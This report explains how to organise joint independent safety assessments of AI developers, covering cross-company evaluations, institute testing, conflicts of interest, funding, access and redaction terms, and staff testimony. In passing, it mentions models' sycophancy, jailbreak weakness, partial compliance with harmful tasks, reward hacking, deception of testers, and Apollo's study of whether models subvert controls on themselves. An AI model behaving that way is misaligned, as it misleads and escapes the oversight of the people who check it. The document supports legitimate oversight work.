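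Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, largely by having a version of Claude act as an automated auditor and hold thousands of simulated conversations with them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported no egregious misalignment in any model and found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated users who wanted help with bombs or drugs. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

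OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and invented more facts.

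Some of these findings are more credible because a competitor made them. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3. Each company's models also faced tests that the company had not thought to prioritise. Anthropic's tests, for example, covered whether a model would report its own user's wrongdoing to outsiders.

The comparisons between the models are much weaker. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that require a model's private reasoning. One of OpenAI's tests may have favored Claude, because OpenAI's staff had found the hostile prompts by attacking their own models and then replayed them against Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

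Neither company examined the other's practices. The models were already on sale, so the results couldn't affect the decision to release them, and neither team saw the other's logs, minutes or security arrangements. Northmoor is unlikely to show those to a rival. Two companies that test each other can also retaliate or tacitly agree to be lenient, and readers of the reports can't rule that out. Rivals are therefore more useful as suppliers of tests than as assessors who sign the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues came to a similar view for practical reasons. They expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because the logistics are demanding, and thought that publishing test materials would scale better.

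### What government institutes have learned by testing together

In November 2024, UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute) announced that it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. An international network of institutes has since run larger exercises, but these are meant to improve methods rather than to rate developers.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which had nine participants. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran the tests and sent the other institutes instructions for marking the results in languages their staff spoke. The UK led the work on cybersecurity. British, Australian and EU teams ran those tests, and others joined them for the analysis. The report doesn't name the models. In Singapore's part,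 one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 percent.

Organisers of a joint assessment can learn more from the disagreements over marking. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 percent of cases and another in 23 to 41 percent. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. The human markers failed these agents because they had partly complied, while some AI judges passed them because they had not finished the task. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding how to mark such borderline cases before the tests begin.

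In June 2026, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea carried out the same evaluation twice, in test environments they built separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes its 12 office tasks, such as sending a welcome email to a new employee without passing on a colleague's password. The institutes agreed on the tasks and the criteria, and ran three models ten times on each task in each environment.

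On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the results for one of the models, Model B, differed sharply:

| Model B, six Singapore-designed tasks | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with every step correct | 58%, best of the three models | 35%, worst of the three |
| Runs with no unsafe handling of data | 100% | 98% |

A reader who had only Singapore's results would have concluded that Model B was both the most capable and the safest. Korea's results support the safety finding on these tasks but show that the capability finding depends on the test's design. This is about the best evidence available of what a second reviewer adds. However, both institutes used the same criteria and the same AI model as judge, so if the criteria or the judge were faulty, they would have agreed on a wrong answer.

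Government testers' access to models can also depend on another government's decisions. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration withdrew the request in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). A British minister then said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but added that a country which relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). An assessment team that relies on a foreign government's institute for its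 biology or cybersecurity work should know who would take over if access stopped halfway through.

### Three ways to organise the team

| | Lead assessor with subcontractors | Panel that signs one report | Parallel reviews, separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps | The lead gives each criterion to one subcontractor | The members divide the criteria between them | Reviewers keep the overlaps; a coordinator can at least merge their requests for documents |
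| Gaps | The lead is responsible for every criterion | The chair checks coverage, if the panel gives the chair that job | Nobody is responsible unless the organisers appoint a coordinator |
| Disagreements | The lead decides | The members negotiate or vote, and may publish a dissent | Nobody decides; readers see both conclusions |
| Main weakness | The lead's blind spots and conflicts affect everything | The wording tends towards what the most cautious member will sign | Highest cost, and a developer can quote the kinder report |

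An arrangement in which a lead assessor hires subcontractors is the easiest for Northmoor, because it has one agreement and one contact. However, the lead might soften a subcontractor's negative findings, so subcontractors need a contractual right to publish a dissent. Without that right, if a biologist found Northmoor's safeguards weak and the lead softened the finding, people outside the assessment might never learn of it.

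Panels work best when their members examine the same evidence as well as sign the same report. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The results, published in October 2026, included several new vulnerabilities. Two people can settle a disagreement by checking the same evidence, but six organisations that have each read a different part of the file can only bargain over the conclusions.

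Parallel reviews provide the most information but waste the most effort, so a mixture is probably better for a full review of Northmoor. If the standard yields 40 criteria, a lead assessor could assign all of them, then have a second organisation independently check the eight where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the isolation of test machines and protection of the weights. If all criteria take equal effort, this adds 20 percent to the work, while a complete second review would add 100 percent. Someone other than the lead should choose the eight criteria, and the second organisation should publish its conclusions on them under its own name.

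### Ties between assessors and developers

Desai points out that the White House accord defines neither independence nor who qualifies as an auditor. The organisers of a joint assessment therefore have to write their own rules on both, and should publish them with the team members' names.

No payment to an assessor should depend on its findings, and an assessor shouldn't earn other income from the developer it reviews. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped design. Equity is harder to handle because many people with the right experience have worked for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. An assessor who holds shares in Northmoor's rival could also profit from a harsh report on Northmoor. The safest rule is that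 nobody who holds equity in any frontier developer rates one, though such people could still help design tests.

METR has a stricter donation policy than most. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The British AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. These government ties don't compromise METR as a reviewer of Northmoor, but if it sat on a panel with the British institute, readers should know that the institute funds METR.

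METR also receives a large number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model, from the companies. Such support has a long history; *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement that developers had given METR computing credits. An assessor can't test a model without running it, and it would be odd to make a non-profit pay Northmoor to do so. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them more like a gift that a company could withdraw after a bad report. A reasonable rule is to accept free use for the review, buy the rest, and publish the value of both. METR already discloses that it receives the tokens.

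An evaluator can come to depend on a developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay it. Six of the eight company-specific reviews and tests listed in METR's *Updates* between March and early November 2026 concerned Anthropic. An evaluator that gets most of its best material from one developer could lose that material by offending it. There is no sign that this dependence has silenced METR, which has publicly criticised Anthropic, most recently over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But the risk is still a reason for evaluators to want access to several companies.

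An assessor who hopes to work for Northmoor next year also has a reason to be lenient, much like a regulator who hopes to join a company they oversee. Northmoor could promise not to recruit anyone on the team for, say, 12 months after the report. That would be simpler than restricting the assessors, but it would make the team harder to staff, because few people can do this work and some would rather decline than give up the chance of a job at Northmoor.

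Who selects the assessor matters at least as much as any of these ties. If Northmoor can pick from ten qualified firms, it can pick the most lenient, and the other nine will learn that leniency wins work. Someone else should choose, with Northmoor free to object on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest or poor security. Anthropic's current policy partly does this by requiring its independent trust to approve outside reviewers.

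### Who pays

Having the developer pay the assessor is simple and can begin at once, so companies that have to hire an auditor by 31 December will probably do it. But it also lets the developer reward a lenient assessor with next year's contract. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring companies to change assessors after a set period. This limits how much an assessor can expect to earn from any one client, but a new assessor needs months to learn how the company works.

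Philanthropy removes that incentive. Koivula and Tlaie judged it unpredictable and insufficient in 2025, but by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is still small compared with the leading companies' capital spending, which Koivula and Tlaie put at $19 billion to $100 billion. It equals less than 0.4 percent of the lowest figure and about 0.07 percent of the highest. The spending figures date from 2025, and METR's commitments may have to last several years. Many people who give to AI safety also already believe that the risks are large, so a developer could fairly ask whether its assessors feel free to report that risks are low.

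Koivula and Tlaie prefer a pooled industry fund. They compare it with the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Each AI company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would together contribute roughly $50 million to $250 million, enough to fund several organisations of METR's size. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

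The fund's weakness is that contributions are voluntary. A company that disliked its report could leave, and knowing this would put pressure on the fund's managers. Developers could reduce that pressure by committing their money for several years before anyone chooses the first assessor. A public levy would solve the problem more completely because companies couldn't opt out, but it would need legislation, and whoever controlled the budget would gain influence over the assessors. Until there is a levy or a fund, the best arrangement for Northmoor is probably a donor-funded core team, with any contribution from the company fixed and paid in advance to a separate body.

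### Arthur Andersen and the credit-rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s cost thousands of people their jobs and pensions. The rule against other income from the developer addresses this failure directly. Concern for its reputation was also supposed to prevent Andersen from failing in this way, but its clients left only after the damage was done.

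If Enron had hired a second auditor in the same way, with the same prospect of consulting work, that firm would have had the same reason to stay quiet. An auditor that someone else chose and paid would have had much less to lose by speaking up, and could have helped if it had seen the same books.

Competition among credit-rating agencies contributed to their failure in the run-up to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that held firm lost business immediately, whereas the penalty for being wrong was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. The agencies were certified by the government, but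 this didn't solve the problem. Scholl tells the story to argue against a market of licensed AI auditors, but the mechanism is clear enough.

If six AI developers each hire their own auditor, the same market could develop. Having several assessors protects the public only if the developer can't choose among them, either because all of them review it and publish their findings or because someone else assigns them. Even then, they can all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.

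Random assignment is one remedy for shopping around. Scholl objects that it also removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods, since a better auditor wins no more clients than a mediocre one. This drawback is smaller for a joint assessment, because assessors would still have to show the organisers good methods to get onto the list from which a lottery picks who goes to Northmoor. But perhaps four or five organisations could lead such a review today, and conflicts would exclude some of them, so the lottery might have only two candidates.

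## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

The assessors need Northmoor's agreement to get access, no matter who picks them, and its lawyers will want to know what the team may see and what it may say afterwards. An access agreement has to settle about ten things. The right-hand column gives terms that would suit a full review of Northmoor. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Subject | What the parties must settle | A workable term |
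|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) | Which ones, with which safeguards removed, and whether assessors can read the model's private reasoning | Every model in internal use when the review begins, plus any checkpoint the assessors ask for |
| Documents | Who chooses them | Assessors receive an index and choose for themselves |
| Staff interviews | Who picks the staff, and who else is in the room | Assessors pick; no manager attends |
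| Incident records | The period, and whether near misses count | Everything from the past 12 months, including cases closed as harmless |
| Duration | Working days, and what stops the clock | 60 days, not counting days when systems are down |
| Security duties | Devices, premises, breach reports | Assessors use Northmoor's laptops and report any breach within 24 hours |
| Sharing among assessors | Who may pass what to whom | Free sharing within the Northmoor team; only results go to teams at rival companies |
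| Redaction | The permitted grounds, and who applies them | A closed list of grounds, with every cut marked |
| Publication | Whether the company must approve | No approval; Northmoor has 15 working days to correct errors |
| Withdrawal | What each side may do and say afterwards | Assessors may publish what they have established and explain why the work stopped |

It is easy to underestimate how much time assessors need. When OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it first gave them two days on site and then let them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one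 of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If Northmoor grants access to every document but allows only a week to read them, its assessors will have the same problem.

Withdrawal terms need to let assessors publish after their access ends. Otherwise, Northmoor could suppress a bad finding by cancelling the review in its last week. Assessors need the same right if they leave because Northmoor keeps refusing to share its logs.

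### How much confidence the access can support

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a review can support. Some of the co-authors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such reviews, so they have some interest in deeper access becoming normal.

| Level | What assessors rely on | What they can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
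|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions | A judgement of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
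| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to withstand deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A first-level review of Northmoor might take a few weeks. The assessors would test one model and read the safety documents the company gave them. They could conclude that the model's safeguards resisted their attacks, but they would be relying on Northmoor's assurance that this was the model it uses. At the second level, they might stay for several months, choose which documents to read, interview staff and trace decisions through meeting minutes. They could then draw some conclusions about how Northmoor manages risk, though a company determined to hide a project could still do so.

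To rule that out, as the fourth level requires, assessors would have to account for what Northmoor's chips were used for, including any undisclosed training run. A single visit isn't enough, because the company could start the hidden run the following week. Brundage and colleagues want a mature system to combine periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fast.

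Companies have signed agreements for deeper access since January. METR's agreement with Anthropic probably supports conclusions at the second level on some subjects, while OpenAI's initial agreements seem closer to the first level. A long stay alone doesn't justify conclusions at a higher level if the company decides which files the assessors open.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until recently, developers approved what their testers published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. Testers had to submit publications for written approval, and the contracts treated the testers' work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. A tester who found a serious problem in an unreleased model therefore needed permission to disclose it and, on a strict reading, to disclose that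 permission was required. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let several testers publish their work.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that people working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

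NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluator that Anthropic announced on 15 October. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

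So far, only METR is in the third tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto these views, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

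METR's right to object publicly to redactions gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a company that removes an embarrassing paragraph by claiming it is a trade secret can expect its assessor to object. The right is weaker than it sounds, because when METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic calls it necessary, readers can't see the passage to check who is right.

The first tier gives Anthropic much more control, which the company defends as a stage in building a relationship with evaluators who are still learning how its models work. This is reasonable for a trial, but would be less so if an evaluator stayed in the first tier for years, because readers of a favourable report would never know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

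### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with its own scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented the agreements partly as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, has the most detailed assignment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, the team receives selected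 models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions during training, and behaviour that the company's monitors flagged.

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comments that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, and a joint assessment should treat this work as help for the developer rather than as a review.

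Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually openly. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

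| Agreement | Who decides on publication | Permitted redactions | What the assessor may say about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic must approve | Any, in effect, since it can refuse approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Those that Anthropic requires | It may challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR | Narrow categories fixed in advance | It may say whether they were justified |
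| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | It may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | It may say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI with METR and Goodfire | The assessor, after redaction | Confidential information | It may disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |

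The phrase "other non-public information" could cover nearly everything Transluce learns on site, because Transluce goes there to see what isn't public. Much depends on how often OpenAI uses the right. Anthropic's predefined categories depend less on goodwill, but it won't be clear how narrow they are until METR publishes.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the more serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives its testers in 2 percent of cases and an internal one in 8 percent. The public report could include only the 2 percent figure, even though the internal model may be writing OpenAI's code. The board's committee will receive the full report, but this helps only if its members act on it.

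### When a redaction removes the evidence

An earlier METR report shows that redaction can remove important findings from an outside review. The report, published on 5 November, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which shared internal data and let METR interview researchers. This work began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The omitted material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

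Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about.

The second argument is a good one, because a company can redact honestly and still leave the public to take a conclusion on trust. The usual rule, that a developer can't cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, doesn't help here, since Anthropic kept an uncomfortable headline finding and removed the reasons for it. It would help to have a second organisation read the complete text and say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

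METR has done part of this for reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In its review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For another report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In a joint assessment, the assessors' own reports could be reviewed in the same way. The second organisation that independently checks Northmoor's most important criteria would be the natural choice to do this, because it already has clearance to see the evidence.

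### Altman's pledge and the terms that followed

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI gives METR access to one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that researchers running independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

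Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, can withhold information from it on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and sets different terms for each assessor.

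OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the company is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. This response has some merit. A team checking four claims about subversion may not need the company's whole Slack archive, and the first assessors on site will find problems with the arrangements that nobody anticipated when drafting the contract.

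But the lack of standards can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had none to follow either and gave METR something close to staff access a month earlier. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the partners are credible, but says that they don't meet the pledge. Judging by the terms of this first phase, he is right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, and the access OpenAI gives then will show whether it was starting small or backing out of the pledge.

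OpenAI has brought in three organisations that will report on how its models behave, and the subjects they cover overlap enough that one could catch another's mistake. This is one advantage over Anthropic's approach, which relies on a single assessor for its deepest review.

### Whether staff can speak to assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over what employees may say. At OpenAI, assessors can talk freely only with staff the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and the company says it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

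Under that process, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is partly sensible. Suppose a Northmoor engineer tells the assessors that her team skips the isolation check when a release is close. She may be wrong or describing one bad week. The assessors should look for records before publishing her claim, and if they find eight tests with no confirmation of the check, they can report that without using her statement.

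The rule works badly for matters that leave no records. If a manager told staff in a corridor not to delay a release, the only evidence would be the testimony of the employees who heard it, and the assessors would have to ask Northmoor to confirm something it would prefer to keep secret. The request could also expose the source, since perhaps only three people were there. A better rule would let assessors publish what several employees told them separately, labelled as testimony and without names, and print the company's denial next to it.

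Anthropic, by contrast, lets staff share anything with METR outside the listed exceptions. It is less clear how METR may use what staff say in its reports. If only the predefined redaction categories apply, METR could publish an engineer's account without asking anyone to attest to it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would let assessors hear such accounts without a manager present.

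In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Korbak, had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told verbally that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said staff would take the dismissals as a warning against working closely with outside safety groups. In a joint letter, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

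Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the company did not say publicly what the information was or which organisation received it.

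Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. Both may be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR could still have passed on something he wasn't supposed to. Either way, the next employee who gets a difficult question from METR will wonder whether a full answer could get them fired, and will probably ask a lawyer or say less.

A written rule would reduce that fear, even if only a law could give staff firm protection. Northmoor could send every employee a one-page list of what they must not share and state that everything else is allowed. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for a good-faith mistake about the list, and to tell the assessors about any dismissal connected with the review. The assessors should publish how many interviews they asked for, how many Northmoor refused and how many employees declined, because a high number of refusals, such as 14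 out of 20 engineers declining, would itself be a finding.

### Keeping one developer's secrets from another

Joint work makes confidentiality harder to maintain. METR has researchers working inside Anthropic and is preparing to examine OpenAI's largest training run. Each company has to trust that what METR learns from it won't help the other, even by accident. An assessor who knows how one developer solved a problem may ask another a question that reveals the solution.

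Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from assessors because they may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded METR team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. In negotiations with evaluators, the companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

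An observer in the room would protect secrets but ruin the interviews. A bar on assessing several developers at once would work much better for individuals than for whole organisations, because few organisations can do this work. Even a bar on individuals would require a separate team for each developer. Teams of six at four developers would take up nearly all of METR's technical staff, leaving few to compare the results.

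Strict separation between teams also removes much of the benefit of having one organisation examine several developers. If the team at Northmoor discovers that test machines can reach the internet through an internal software server, the teams at its rivals should check for the same weakness. One solution is a small coordinating group that never enters any of the companies. It would receive each team's results in a standard form and send out general warnings, such as "check whether internal software servers have internet access", without naming the source. When only two or three developers take part, some people will guess which one it was. The agreements should therefore state in advance that general safety lessons may be shared, but not details of a company's systems.

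Assessors at the same developer need to share more. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess whether strong tests bring out subversion, while Transluce checks whether the company's tests can detect deception. If Transluce finds they can't, Apollo should trust a clean result from those tests much less. A joint agreement should let the two exchange evidence as they work. With separate contracts, each might have to ask OpenAI's permission before warning the other, or learn of a problem from the other's published report.

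### One report in three versions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR reported on its review of four developers. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. A joint assessment also needs a version for assessors who work at other developers, which would disclose more than the public report but less than the private ones.

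In the Northmoor example, eight of the thirty hacking tests lacked confirmed isolation. In one of those eight, the machine could reach the internet through an internal server, and the engineer has told the assessors why her team skipped the isolation check.

| | Full private version | Version shared among assessors | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Northmoor's executives and board committee, the assessors at Northmoor, a regulator if the agreement or the law provides for it | The coordinating group and the teams at other developers | Everyone |
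| Result | 22 of 30, with a list of the tests | 22 of 30, with the sampling method and how the team counted unclear cases | 22 of 30, with a short account of the method |
| The open connection | The server, its settings and the dates | The type of weakness and how to look for it | One machine was connected to the internet, and whether Northmoor has fixed this |
| The engineer's account | What she said, without her name | Staff reported skipping checks under time pressure | The same, with Northmoor's reply |
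| Redactions | None | Marked, with the ground for each | Marked, with the ground for each and its effect on the conclusion |

The result has to be the same in all three versions. If the assessors described Northmoor's controls as inadequate in the private version but as having room for improvement in the public one, they would be misleading the public, even if they had followed the redaction rules carefully. They should therefore settle the result and the main conclusion before anyone discusses redactions, and write all three versions themselves.

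When a report covers only a few developers, a company can sometimes work out a rival's result even if names are left out. Suppose the public report covers only Northmoor and one rival, with thirty tests each, and gives their combined result as isolation confirmed in 80 percent of tests, which is 48 out of 60. Northmoor knows that 22 of those were its own, so its rival must have 26. With so few developers, it is safer to agree from the start that each company's result will appear under its own name.

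Northmoor receives the draft 15 working days before publication. It can correct factual errors and propose redactions, naming a permitted ground for each. If it shows that two of the eight unconfirmed tests never involved a running model, the assessors change the figure to 22 out of 28 in every version. If Northmoor asks them to delete the engineer's account because it is embarrassing, they refuse. If the server is still open on the publication date, they withhold the passage about it until Northmoor closes the server, for 45 days at most, and publish the rest on time.

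## Gathering evidence and judging whether it is enough

With the agreement in place, the assessors can start checking Northmoor's claims. They can read documents, interview staff, inspect records, repeat the company's own tests and run new ones. The later methods in this list tend to cost more and depend less on what Northmoor says about itself.

### Documents and interviews

A policy document shows what a company decided and when, and minutes may show who objected, but neither shows that anyone followed the policy. Documents that staff wrote for each other are better evidence than a summary for outsiders, because the people who wrote the summary had time to leave out the awkward parts. The assessors should therefore read the emails from the week of a release as well as the account Northmoor prepared afterwards.

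Reviewers who only read a developer's report can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but they will rarely catch a wrong number, because they don't see where it came from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this kind of review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

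Assessors can learn more from documents by listing the assumptions their conclusion would depend on and asking the company to confirm each one in writing. METR calls this an assurance checklist. It used one in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and reported that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are still only the company's word, but they can be disproved, unlike a general assurance of good practice. If Northmoor writes that it never trained a model on the test questions, for example, a training log can later prove it wrong.

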